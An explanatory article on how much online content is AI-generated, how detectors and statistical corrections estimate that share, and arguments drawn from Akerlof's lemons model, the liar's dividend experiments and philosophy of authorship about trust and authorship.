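# How the spread of AI-generated content affects trust, authorship and online reputation

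## What AI-generated content is and how much of it people meet online

AI-generated content is text, images, audio or video that a generative model produced wholly or mostly. Generative models are computer programs trained on very large collections of existing works to produce new ones on request. They reached the general public in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Computers could already write text automatically, but they used to need a template for each kind. Now a one-line request is enough, and in *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem*, Weedon, François and Ponak (2026) put the cost of producing one more item at close to zero.

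AI-generated content affects trust because audiences could once assume that a published work came from a person, and that a large body of good work had taken somebody time and skill. How far that assumption has weakened depends partly on how much online content is AI-generated. In 2022 the European police agency Europol expected AI to generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Researchers and companies have since measured shares from about 1% to about 50%, and the figures differ mostly because the researchers and companies counted different things.

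### The terms, and where they blur

AI-assisted content is work by a person who used a generative model to draft, edit or polish part of it. Slop is a disparaging word for low-quality AI-generated content published in bulk. The best-known early examples were the "Shrimp Jesus" pictures of 2024, surreal images that combined Jesus with crustaceans. Spam networks used many of them to build audiences on Facebook, which they later directed to scam sites or pages full of advertisements. Not everything people call slop fits that pattern. Weedon and colleagues reported on a March 2026 workshop held by Columbia University, with 20 participants from technology companies, universities, journalism and advocacy. They found no agreed definition of slop, and the participants could not settle whether the word should carry a judgement, since some of the material is satire and some of it pleases the people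 who see it.

Weedon and colleagues also describe an attempt by Chantal Shaib's group at Northeastern University to measure slop. Professional editors' judgments of what counted as slop tended to track how useful, accurate and well written a text was, but existing software could not reliably reproduce those judgments. So there is no trustworthy count of slop, and the available counts cover AI-generated and AI-assisted work of any quality.

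A work's provenance is who or what made it, and with which tools. AI disclosure means telling the audience that AI had a part in making it. A work has a provenance whether or not anyone discloses it, and readers can seldom tell what it is from the finished text. A reporter may ask a model for a first draft and then rewrite it, or write the draft and ask the model to smooth it. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) cites such mixtures as the reason counting AI writing is still messy.

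How much text counts as AI-generated depends partly on the definition. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, took 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written together with a current language model. The collection records the model's share of each text, and the median is 77%. They ran two AI detectors, programs that estimate from the wording whether a model wrote something, on these texts. Open Pangram flagged 94% of them and Binoculars 34%. Part of that gap is detector error, but part of it arises because a text that is three-quarters machine-written has no correct label until somebody chooses a definition, and researchers have chosen differently. Visokay and colleagues count any page that a model generated or edited. He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, looked instead for websites whose prose is mostly or entirely machine-written,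 and designed their method to classify a site as human-written if its owner wrote the pages and a model only polished them.

### New text and accumulated text

People discussing how much of the internet is AI-generated often conflate three quantities: the AI-generated share of new uploads, of everything online, and of what people read or hear. While AI use is growing, the share of new uploads is higher than the share of everything online, because many pages date from before the tools existed. The share of what people read or hear depends on where their attention goes, so an AI-generated page that nobody opens adds to the share of everything online without affecting this one.

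In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, found signs of AI authorship more often in newer web pages than across all the pages they sampled. They drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and ran Open Pangram on them to detect AI-written text. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. The second figure is less reliable because only 10% to 15% of the pages carry a date, and the researchers caution in their methodology that these are not a random subset of the web.

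*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English-language websites from the Internet Archive in 33 monthly steps between August 2022 and May 2025. By May 2025, about 35% of newly published sites were wholly or partly AI-generated, as The Decoder reported in *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*.

The highest figure for text comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, which the marketing agency Graphite published in May 2026. Graphite drew 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl, with publication dates between January 2020 and March 2026, and averaged the results of three commercial detectors. The share of new articles that were mainly AI-generated reached 36% a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years. Since early 2025 it has stayed near 50%. Graphite guesses that publishers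 stopped expanding their use of AI because AI-generated articles do badly in search results. The agency sells search marketing, so it has a stake in that explanation. Its error tests are open to inspection, and each detector wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the articles that predate ChatGPT.

Newspapers are far below these levels. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 American papers put online between June and September 2025. The commercial version of Pangram labelled about 9% of them AI-generated (5.2%) or mixed (3.9%). The share was 1.7% at papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Weather was by far the most affected topic. At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, the detector flagged 0.7% of news articles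 but 4.5% of opinion pieces, and guest contributors wrote many of the flagged pieces.

Readers of those newspapers would rarely have known about the AI use. Russell and colleagues manually checked 200 flagged articles and found that only seven disclosed it. Of the 200 outlets that published them, 186 had no public policy on AI. The "mixed" label means that some passages look machine-written and others do not. It does not distinguish a reporter who pasted in a generated summary from one who had a model rework several paragraphs.

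### How detectors err, and how to correct for it

All these counts rely on software that makes mistakes, because human readers are too unreliable to do the counting. The mistakes do not cancel out. An example from He and Govindan shows how the share of false flags depends on the base rate, which is the share of all works in a setting that are AI-generated. Suppose 5% of websites are machine-written, and a detector catches all of them but also flags 1% of human-written sites. Out of 10,000 sites, it flags 500 machine-written ones and 95 human-written ones, so roughly one flag in six is false. That proportion rises as the base rate falls.

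Visokay and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to correct for detector errors. They sampled 5.1 million pages in many languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. Their correction requires knowing how often each detector wrongly flags human text and how often it catches machine text.

The researchers estimated how often the detector Open Pangram raises false alarms by running it on pages from 2019 to 2021. Capable language models were not in general use before 2022, so they treated nearly every flag on those pages as an error. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the pages that mix English with another language. To check that these flags were errors, the researchers ran a stronger commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

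The share of AI-generated texts that a detector catches cannot be measured on the web, because nobody knows for certain which web pages are machine-written. The researchers measured it on test collections of known origin instead. Open Pangram caught 72% of the AI-generated texts in one large English collection, but only 36% of those in other languages. The researchers left out collections that a detector had trained on, because its near-perfect scores there would have overstated its accuracy and made the final estimate about a fifth too low.

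With both numbers in hand, the basic correction is short. Let *p* be the true share of AI pages, *s* the rate at which the detector catches them, and *f* the rate of false alarms. The share of pages that the detector flags is then

*flagged* = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*, and therefore *p* = (*flagged* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

For English text, the detector correctly flags 72% of AI-generated pages (*s* = 0.72) and wrongly flags 4.5% of human-written ones (*f* = 0.045). If it flags 25% of all pages, the true share of AI-generated pages is (0.25 − 0.045) / (0.72 − 0.045), or about 30%. If it flags 4.5%, the true share is zero. With these error rates, the raw count is too high when AI text makes up less than about 14% of pages and too low when it makes up more.

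The full statistical model does this separately for groups of pages that share a language, length, type of web address and level of prominence, because error rates vary among them. It combines Open Pangram with Binoculars, which instead measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. The model estimates the error rates and the true shares together, so uncertainty about the error rates widens the margins of error on the shares. It also lets each detector's error rates shift once after 2021, in case the detectors perform differently on newer text. It weights each group by its actual number of pages because the sample deliberately over-represents prominent sites.

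The estimate for August 2026 is 23.6%, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. The real uncertainty is wider, because a yearly rise in flagged pages could mean either that AI text is spreading or that the detector is wrongly flagging more human text, and the data alone cannot fully separate the two. When Visokay and colleagues let the false-alarm rate drift over time in a small pilot, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. With no shift at all, it rose to 27.7%, but that version fitted the data much worse. The estimate also depends heavily on Open Pangram, because Binoculars was nearly uninformative on real web pages. "About a quarter" is a fair reading if detectors have not steadily worsened on human writing.

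With new models, detectors can make the opposite error and miss machine-written text. He and Govindan, who also relied on Binoculars, generated 67 websites with the site builder Wix after it changed its software in September 2026. Their method had caught nearly all of the older Wix sites but recognised none of the new ones. It also missed every site they made with several of the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In Common Crawl, the share of newly archived sites that they classed as machine-written rose to 25.0% in early 2025 and then fell to 20.9% in early 2026. They suspect it fell because machine-written sites had become harder to detect.

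### Why the figures differ

| Study | What it counts | When a text counts as AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English-language articles, early 2026 | Mainly AI-generated | 50% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites, mid-2025 | Wholly or partly AI | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, any language, August 2026 | Generated or edited by AI | 24% |
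| Bestvater and colleagues | All English-language pages, July 2026 | Detector score of at least 0.2 out of 1 | 10% |
| Russell and colleagues | US newspaper articles, summer 2025 | Wholly or partly AI | 9% |

The age of the content explains much of the difference between the figures in the table, because the two highest cover only new material. The kind of publisher explains more of the difference. Graphite included only pages with the technical markup for articles, a format that suits marketing blogs, while newspapers have editors and reputations to protect.

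The gap between Pew's 10% and the 24% of Visokay and colleagues is the hardest to explain, since both groups ran Open Pangram on the same archive a month apart. The gap is wider for English pages, the only ones Pew sampled, because Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8% for pages wholly in English. The main cause seems to be that the groups counted different pages. Visokay and colleagues dropped every page with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removes login screens and bare menus, whereas Pew kept such pages and ran the detector on the whole body text. Visokay and colleagues calculate that the detector would flag 13% to 19% of pages with a denominator like Pew's. That is still above 10%, and the two groups' different cut-off scores may account for some of the remaining difference.

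Graphite's plateau is also hard to reconcile with Visokay and colleagues' finding that growth has sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year before January 2025 to 8.1 since. If a steady half of new articles were AI-generated, the AI share of everything online would keep rising, but more and more slowly as it approached 50%. Perhaps the recent growth is in pages that are not articles, such as small businesses' service descriptions, or owners are rewriting old pages with AI. A drifting detector would produce the same pattern.

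The studies are also not fully independent of one another, because every row of the table relies on some version of Pangram, alone or with other detectors. Two of Russell's co-authors built the software, and the company gave Visokay and colleagues free credits, though it had no say in their research. Pangram has done well in outside tests. In a small trial by He and Govindan, the commercial version sorted all 1,320 pages correctly. A consistent error in Pangram would still shift all of these figures in the same direction.

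### What reaches readers and listeners

None of the figures so far measures what people see online. Visokay and colleagues come closest, because they sorted sites by how central they are in the web's network of links, using PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to a site. In the most central tier, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site, 11.6% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. In the least central tier, which includes dog-walking services and roofing contractors, 27.5% did. The two outermost tiers hold about 70% of all pages and account for nearly 80% of the growth since the end of 2021. AI-generated or AI-edited text also appeared on 29.5% of .com pages, but only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages.

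PageRank can stand in for exposure because it approximates how much time someone following links at random would spend on each site. Visokay and colleagues define a PageRank-based measure of exposure but do not report a result for it. Their tier figures imply a value of roughly 16% to 21%, somewhat below the share of pages. However, real people do not follow links at random. They arrive from search engines or stay inside apps and social networks, which Common Crawl hardly reaches.

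To measure how often AI-generated sites appear in search results, He and Govindan entered 10,000 titles from the instruction site wikiHow into Microsoft's search engine Bing between February and August 2025. Of the 18,169 sites in the results that had enough text to judge, 13.6% were mostly machine-written. For 43.8% of the queries, at least one such site was in the top ten results. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than others, with a median rank of 12 against 11. Graphite, however, says that AI-generated articles largely do not appear in Google or in ChatGPT's answers. Both findings can be true, since the search engines differ and how-to questions are an obvious target for mass-produced pages. Neither group measured clicks, so the findings don't show how often people read the AI-generated pages that appeared.

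Music offers a clear contrast between supply and exposure, because streaming services can measure both how many AI-generated tracks they receive and how often those tracks are played. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Paris-based service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. Those tracks drew between 1% and 3% of streams. Deezer judged up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent, meaning that somebody manipulated the play counts, and it withholds royalties from them. If the 85% figure still held, genuine plays of AI tracks would make up less than half a percent of all streams on the service.

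Deezer licenses its detection software to other music companies, so it benefits if the industry believes that large numbers of AI tracks are being uploaded and that fraud is the motive. The low share of streams is less suspect, because it does little to help sell the software. But that share doesn't reflect taste alone. Deezer removes the AI tracks it detects from automatic recommendations and keeps them out of its editors' playlists, so listeners find them mainly by searching or following a link.

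## Two views of trust: that it collapses, or that audiences adapt

People who study AI-generated content agree that AI has made content very cheap to produce, but disagree about how audiences will respond. Some expect trust to collapse because audiences who cannot tell human work from machine work will doubt all of it, including genuine evidence and the work of honest authors. Others expect audiences to adapt, as they did to photography, film and Photoshop, mainly by relying on sources they already know.

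### Judging every work by the average

The collapse view draws on an economic argument from Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which examines what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. In his example, the owner of a used car learns over time whether it is good or a "lemon", but a buyer can't tell, so good cars and lemons sell at one price, which reflects the average car on offer. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average quality then falls, the price falls with it, and more owners withdraw. Akerlof compared this to Gresham's law, by which bad money drives out good, but he noted that people can presumably tell bad money from good, while used-car buyers can't tell a lemon from a good car.

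Written work fits the same pattern if readers cannot tell who or what made it. Suppose that a human-made work is worth 10 to a reader and a machine-made one 2, and let *q* be the share of works that machines made. A work of unknown origin is then worth, on average,

10 × (1 − *q*) + 2 × *q* = 10 − 8*q*.

Suppose also that authors receive, in money or attention, what readers think an unknown work is worth, and that a human author needs 7 to continue. She leaves once *q* passes 3/8, even though her work is as good as before and readers would still give 10 for it if they could recognise it.

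When some human authors leave, their departure can cause others to leave. Suppose readers value human works at 10 and machine-made works at 2, but can't tell them apart. Of 100 works, 40 are by machines and 60 are by as many human authors, half of whom will stay only if their work is valued at 7 or more, and half if it is valued at 6 or more. Readers value each work at the average, 6.8, so the 30 authors who need 7 leave. Machines now account for 40 of the remaining 70 works, or 57%, and the average falls to about 5.4. The other 30 authors, who would have stayed at 6.8, then leave as well, and only machine-made works remain.

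In Akerlof's model, the market can disappear entirely. He assumed that the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, that each owner values her car at its quality, and that buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. Every sale could therefore benefit both sides. But at any price *p*, only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell, so the average car on offer has quality *p*/2. Buyers value that car at only three-quarters of *p*, so nobody buys.

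A careful author cannot rescue such a market by writing better, because "the returns for good quality accrue mainly to the entire group", as Akerlof put it. Her work raises the average quality slightly, and every other seller shares the benefit, including the machines' owners. Akerlof also concluded that the losses from dishonesty include the honest trade that no longer takes place, as well as the money that cheated buyers lose. In the example, readers lose 60 works that they valued at 10 and that their authors would have supplied for 6 or 7.

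How closely this describes online writing depends on how much of it is machine-made and how much less that work is worth. If about half of new English-language articles are mainly AI-generated, as Graphite estimates, an unknown article in the example is worth 6, too little for the author who needs 7. At the 9% that Russell and colleagues found in American newspapers, it is worth about 9.3. If machine-made works were worth 8 instead of 2, an unknown work could never be worth less than 8, and neither group of authors would leave. Akerlof also assumes that buyers learn nothing by inspecting the goods. Readers used to learn something from fluent prose because it was a costly signal, meaning an act that is harder for people who lack the ability. Now anyone can get fluent prose from a chatbot.

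### How doubt helps liars

The lemons argument is about works that people choose to read, and a related argument is about evidence. In *Deep Fakes*, the American law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) used the title's term for highly realistic digital falsifications of images, video and audio. They expected many people to believe such fakes, but they also described a harm that requires no fake. Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on camera doing wrong can claim that the genuine recording is fake. They called this advantage for the guilty the "liar's dividend".

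As in the lemons market, viewers who can't tell genuine recordings from fakes give a genuine one only the credibility of an average one. Teaching the public to doubt fakes also makes people readier to doubt the truth, so the liar's dividend, in Chesney and Citron's words, "flows, perversely, in proportion to success in educating the public".

Chesney and Citron expected the damage to spread beyond individual scandals. Journalists might hesitate to publish genuine footage of disturbing events for fear that it was fake. If people no longer believe what they see and hear, they argued, "power flows to those whose opinions are most prominent", which favours authoritarian leaders.

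More recent versions of the collapse view emphasize volume. In *Slopaganda*, Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025) define the title word as unwanted AI-generated content that people spread to manipulate beliefs for political ends. They argue that it exceeds older propaganda by orders of magnitude in scale, speed and the range of audiences it can address. A propagandist with a generative model can write a different message for each reader, while a newspaper looks the same to everyone. Refuting a false claim takes far more effort than producing it, so fact-checkers fall behind. Weedon and colleagues point out that information scientists warned long before generative AI that information overload can damage people's trust and judgement.

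Klincewicz and colleagues also rely on the illusory truth effect, the well-replicated finding that people rate a statement as truer after encountering it several times. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the collapse view, because people who believe whatever they hear most often are still trusting, even if they trust the wrong things. The authors acknowledge that researchers still need to work out how frequent repetition combines with other influences on persuasion.

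### Experiments on the liar's dividend

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested Chesney and Citron's idea in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real incident in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. None of the four was still in office or running for it. All five experiments presented the incidents as text, and two also showed some participants the video.

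In four of the experiments, the politician then either did not reply or falsely dismissed the story in a statement the researchers had written. One version of the statement appealed to general uncertainty about what is real, and another blamed political opponents. Participants said on a five-point scale whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the four answers into one score.

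Both false statements raised support for the politician among people who had read about the remark. Across the experiments, the appeal to uncertainty raised it by 0.17 standard deviations (SD) and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. An SD measures how widely answers vary, which allows effects on different questions to be compared, and political psychologists regard 0.2 as a medium-sized effect. In the first experiment, about 44% of participants who saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read one of the false statements.

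When people had watched the remark on video, three of four tests found no clear gain. In the other, from November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 SD. Schiff and colleagues suggest that growing awareness of deepfakes may explain this gain, since 22% of participants had never heard of them in February 2021 but only 8% in November 2022. The midterm elections had also just taken place and may have sharpened party loyalties. The comparison between text and video is also imperfect, because politicians facing a text report only had to deny it, while those facing a video had to make the bolder claim that somebody had fabricated it.

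The comparison with ordinary denial gives less support to the collapse view. In October 2021, Schiff and colleagues gave 2,996 people one of three replies to a text report: an appeal to uncertainty about misinformation, a plain denial or an apology. The appeal to uncertainty produced 0.10 SD more support than the apology and 0.06 SD more than the plain denial, though the latter difference could be due to chance. Politicians denied scandals long before anyone had heard of deepfakes, so the liar's dividend may largely be the benefit they already gained from denial. The researchers raise this possibility themselves. They also suggest that plain denials, too, may work better now than they once did, which their data cannot rule out.

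The false statements may not have worked by making people doubt the facts. Three of the experiments found no significant change in belief. In the last experiment, the researchers asked more directly whether the politician "really said" the words, and belief fell from 44% to about 35%. A false dismissal did not lower trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was 0.12 SD lower after a false dismissal than after an apology, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the journalists were right. In one experiment, a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim eliminated a small gain in support.

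These experiments ended the month ChatGPT was released, so the reassuring result for video predates the tools that let anybody make a convincing clip. In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (*Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, 2026) showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine video of one of two American state politicians slurring their words. Participants were asked to imagine finding it on social media next to a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology or a false statement that the video was a deepfake.

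Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology. They were also more inclined to think that somebody had manipulated the video, by 0.9 points on a similar scale. The effect is large, but the comparison exaggerates it because a politician who apologises confirms the drunkenness. No group saw the politician stay silent, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of lying from the harm of confessing. The belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings. The result therefore does not overturn the video findings of Schiff and colleagues, who compared lying with silence. It does show that people will doubt genuine footage of a politician they do not know just because that politician calls it fake. Again, the false claim itself had no measurable effect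 on trust in the media.

### The case that audiences adapt

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that worries about generative AI and false information are "overblown". Their central claim is that demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories were already abundant, free and easy to find before ChatGPT, yet the average internet user consumed very few of them. A small, very active minority consumed most. These people have the same access as everyone else, but they differ in their low trust in institutions or their strong partisanship. Making false stories cheaper to produce therefore mainly adds to a supply that most people already ignore.

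They also point out that better tools help honest publishers. People see far more reliable news than misinformation, so AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation by 20 to 100 times as much as it raises that of reliable news for the net effect to favor misinformation.

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) extended the argument to elections, using counts from 2024, when many people had expected a flood of deepfakes. Among 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India, fewer than two dozen contained AI-generated content. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute confirmed 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election. Meta reported that AI-generated items made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms around that year's elections. Politicians and their supporters mostly misled people in older ways,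 with false statements and real pictures taken out of context.

Such counts leave out any fake so convincing that nobody recognised it. Simon and Altay concede that researchers need much better data, but argue that mass persuasion by AI would have left traces, such as gaps between polls and results. A harder problem is that the counts describe 2024, and Visokay and colleagues estimate that the AI share of web pages has grown faster since then.

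Simon and Altay argue that people judge a message largely by who sends it. Viewers are more likely to believe a blurry phone video shared by the BBC than a sharp one from an ordinary account, because they trust the BBC to have checked it. Sources that depend on such trust have strong reasons to protect it, and Simon and Altay write that using AI to mislead an audience, and getting caught by competitors, "would be a death sentence for most news sources". They grant that people may grow more sceptical of new information online. But rather than doubt everything, people "may become more selective about whom they trust", and established news organisations might notice little change.

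One experiment in Germany offers some evidence that trust collapses. Weikmann and colleagues (2024) found that people who had seen a deepfake considered all types of media less credible, even after learning that the clip was fake. Participants saw only one short clip and the researchers did not follow up with them, so it is not known whether the doubt lasted.

Those who expect audiences to adapt see the liar's dividend as an old tactic. Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape, a recording of his own remarks, years before ChatGPT existed. Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that such denials succeed or fail mainly because of partisanship and people's existing trust in the speaker, whatever the technology. The experiments only partly support this argument. Blaming opponents worked best among members of the politician's own party, with a gain of 0.28 SD, but it also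 produced a gain of 0.17 SD among supporters of the other party, who had no party loyalty to the politician.

Those who expect audiences to adapt also point to history. Staged photographs, edited broadcasts and Photoshop all raised fears that people would stop believing pictures, and each time people developed ways to check them. Simon and Altay see the present alarm as part of what the psychologist Amy Orben calls a "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", in which the public and its institutions overreact to each new technology. Weedon and colleagues add that critics dismissed tabloids, internet memes and reality television as trash, but later found that they mattered more than expected. These precedents show that audiences can adapt, but none of the earlier tools could write an article or invent a scene on request.

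Alarm may also do damage. Simon, Altay and Mercier caution that excessive warnings can lower trust in accurate news, and Chesney and Citron made a similar point about educating the public. Simon and Altay describe research by Thorson (2024) in which news coverage that presented misinformation as a social media problem lowered people's trust in news on social media and raised their trust in print news. If that pattern is typical, warnings shift trust from one source to another rather than simply destroying it. Simon and Altay expect the effects of alarm, like those of AI, to be small compared with the other causes of declining trust.

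The demand argument has a gap because it concerns only false political content, which committed people seek out. Much AI-generated content is neither political nor false, and it reaches people who never asked for it. People who type a practical question into a search engine don't choose which sources appear, and He and Govindan found that machine-written sites are often among Bing's top results. Simon and Altay themselves tell readers to search Google for "baby peacock" to see a part of the internet full of AI-generated content. Simon, Altay and Mercier also note that their evidence comes mainly from wealthy democracies with strong news media, and that the harm could be greater elsewhere.

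### How known names break the lemons result

Relying on familiar sources answers the lemons argument, because the market fails only while buyers cannot connect a good to its maker. Wikisum's *The market for lemons*, a set of notes on Akerlof's article, lists guarantees, certification and repeated dealing through brand names or chains among the remedies. Akerlof described merchants who can recognise quality, guarantee it, and profit from the gap between what sellers need and what buyers would pay. Editors and publishers do much the same for writing. In the example, a trusted editor could buy a human author's work for 7 and offer it to readers for 10.

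An author can also vouch for her own work by signing it. Suppose regular readers pay her 10 for each work, 3 more than she needs. If she signed a machine-made work that cost her nothing, she would collect 10 once, then earn nothing more from those readers if they noticed and left. Four honest works would bring her a surplus of 12, so she earns more by being honest if she expects to sell at least four works under that name. Readers who understand this have a reason to trust her even though they cannot check any single page.

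The calculation depends heavily on the chance of discovery. If each substitution has only a one-in-ten chance of being discovered, she can expect to sell nearly ten machine-made works before her readers leave, and honesty is more profitable only if she expects to sell about 33 works or more. Reputation therefore protects trust best where rivals, critics or regular readers look closely, as they do with national newspapers, and least where nobody checks.

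Reputation also does little for new authors, who have no regular readers. A new author's first works earn only what an unknown work is worth. When half of all works are machine-made, that is 6, which is 1 less than she needs for each work. If readers take ten works to learn her name, her total shortfall is 10, and she can recover it with four later works. When nine in ten works are machine-made, an unknown work is worth 2.8, her shortfall over ten works is 42, and she needs 14 later works to recover it. The adaptation view could therefore be right about the BBC and established novelists, while the collapse view could be right about newcomers and anonymous pages.

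Credible proof of how a work was made would help newcomers most. Lecture notes from MIT describe what economists call the full disclosure principle as roughly the inverse of the lemons principle. If human authors could prove how they worked, those with the most to gain would do so, and readers would then think less of works without proof. That would push more human authors to provide it, until a lack of proof suggested that a machine had written the work. In the example, a human author gains from any proof that costs her less than 3 per work, as long as the machines' owners cannot fake it.

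### Where the two views part

Much of the disagreement turns on questions that researchers can study:

- How well can people tell machine-made work from human work when nobody has labelled it?
- How much less do people value a work once they believe that a machine made it?
- Does contact with AI-generated content lower trust in every source, or does it send people towards the ones they know, as an experiment with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* set out to learn?
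- Do human authors lose readers and income to machines, or to the suspicion that they used one, until some of them give up?
- Can a newcomer still show enough skill and effort in her writing to become known?
- Can labels and certificates do for unknown authors what a reputation does for established ones?
- Does calling genuine evidence AI-made help a liar more than a plain denial would?

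## Two views of authorship: whether it matters who made a work

The lemons example assumed that a human-made work is worth 10 to a reader and a machine-made one 2. Some of that gap may reflect quality, since much machine-made text is vague or wrong. Philosophers and critics disagree about whether any gap should remain when the two works are identical. If no gap should remain, readers lose nothing when they mistake a good machine-made text for a human one.

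### The case that the maker matters

The dispute began with forgery, long before generative AI. In 1937 a Rotterdam museum unveiled a biblical scene that a leading authority called the masterpiece of the seventeenth-century Dutch painter Johannes Vermeer. After the Second World War, the Dutch authorities arrested the painter Han van Meegeren on suspicion of selling a national treasure to the enemy, because a Vermeer he had dealt in had reached Hermann Göring's collection. In custody he confessed that he had painted the "Vermeers" himself, including the one in Rotterdam. The two views differ on whether his confession should change anyone's opinion of the picture, since the picture itself was still the same.

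In *Artistic Crimes*, the philosopher Denis Dutton argues that people value a work of art partly as a performance, something a person did within particular limits. He imagines a listener who admires the speed and control on a recording of Liszt's piano studies, then learns that the pianist played at practice tempo and an engineer sped up the recording. The sound is the same, but the feat the listener admired never took place. Dutton thinks the same is true of paintings. Some fifteenth-century Italian painters had to give the Virgin Mary a red robe and a blue cloak, colours that are hard to harmonise. A viewer who knows this rule can see how the painter solved a problem, not just a pleasant combination of colours.

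Some words of praise make sense only if a work has a maker. Dutton borrows John Dewey's example of people who admire an object they think was carved, then discover that it is a natural accident. They can still call it "jagged" or "fragile", but no longer "witty" or "economical", because those words imply that somebody made a choice. Dutton also reports the philosopher Kendall Walton's comment that the Grand Canyon, if an all-powerful God had made it, would be "too easy to be impressive". Readers may respond the same way to a sonnet that a chatbot produces in seconds, however good its lines are.

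Dutton, though, objects to deception, not machinery. He would accept sped-up recordings if listeners knew about the engineer's part, but he objects to a pianist who promises an improvisation and then plays a prepared piece, even though every note is the pianist's own. By that standard, publishing a labelled AI-generated story is harmless, but inventing a human author for it is not. This difference was central to a dispute in December 2026. Felapton (2026), in *GenAI is like a magnet for poor decision-making*, quotes the fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* on *Daedalus*, a journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that had knowingly published AI-generated fiction. *Clarkesworld* called that the journal's own problem, but objected to the generated biography of the "author", which mentioned *Clarkesworld* and two other magazines.

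Dutton's argument is weakest where he claims that an interest in origins is part of the concept of art. A reader who enjoys a poem for its sound can reply that she doesn't care whether it counts as art.

Psychologists have studied why non-philosophers care about a work's origins. *Art and authenticity* (Newman and Bloom, 2012) reports five experiments in which participants read about an original object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture, and a duplicate of it. Participants valued original art because they saw it as a unique creative performance, as Dutton would expect, and because the artist had physical contact with it, which the researchers call contagion. Pacific Standard's *Why Original Artworks Move Us More Than Reproductions* describes a later study in which participants spoke of the artist's "heart and soul". Newman stressed that these findings concern what people think makes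 originals valuable, not what really does. Contagion applies only loosely to online writing, because a text file has no original that the author touched.

A work can also be an act of communication, which needs somebody who means it. *AI Slop*, a literature review by MINT Research, draws on the philosopher David Enoch's account of how people give one another reasons. When a person tells you something, you can treat her word as a reason to believe it and hold her to it later. Much AI-generated text looks like such testimony, but nobody vouches for it.

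This argument requires less of an author than Dutton's does, because the person who means the words need not have composed them. Cable points out in *AI-generated content, trust and authorship* that people don't automatically distrust a politician for reading out an elegant speech that someone else wrote. Irvin (2005) argued similarly in *Appropriation and Authorship in Contemporary Art* that artists who reuse other people's works are still authors, because they bear ultimate responsibility for what they try to achieve. By the same reasoning, a blogger who decides what a post is for, checks it and answers for it could be its author even if a model generated the sentences. Existing terms don't fit such cases well. According to the introductory note to Earp's *Human slop, AI criticism, and schmauthorship* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude produced most of the post, and Earp's byline stands for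 something like editorship, or "schmauthorship".

### The case that only the work matters

The writer Arthur Koestler, whom Dutton criticizes, held that a work's origin is incidental to its artistic merit. He thought that anyone who pays an enormous sum for a Picasso drawing but has no interest in a reproduction they can't distinguish from it is at best confused and at worst a snob.

Literary critics reached a related position for different reasons. In "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946), W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued that a poem shouldn't be judged by its author's intention. A successful poem shows what the poet was trying to do, and her letters and diaries can't repair one that fails. Roland Barthes went further in "The Death of the Author" (1967), describing a text as a weave of quotations from the surrounding culture whose meanings come together in the reader rather than the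 writer. His description fits the output of a language model fairly well, since the model is trained on other people's writing.

Both essays are mainly about how to interpret a text, so neither settles the question about machines. A reader can ignore an author's intentions when interpreting a poem and still admire the author's skill. Wimsatt and Beardsley also assumed that a poem's words come from a person's mind.

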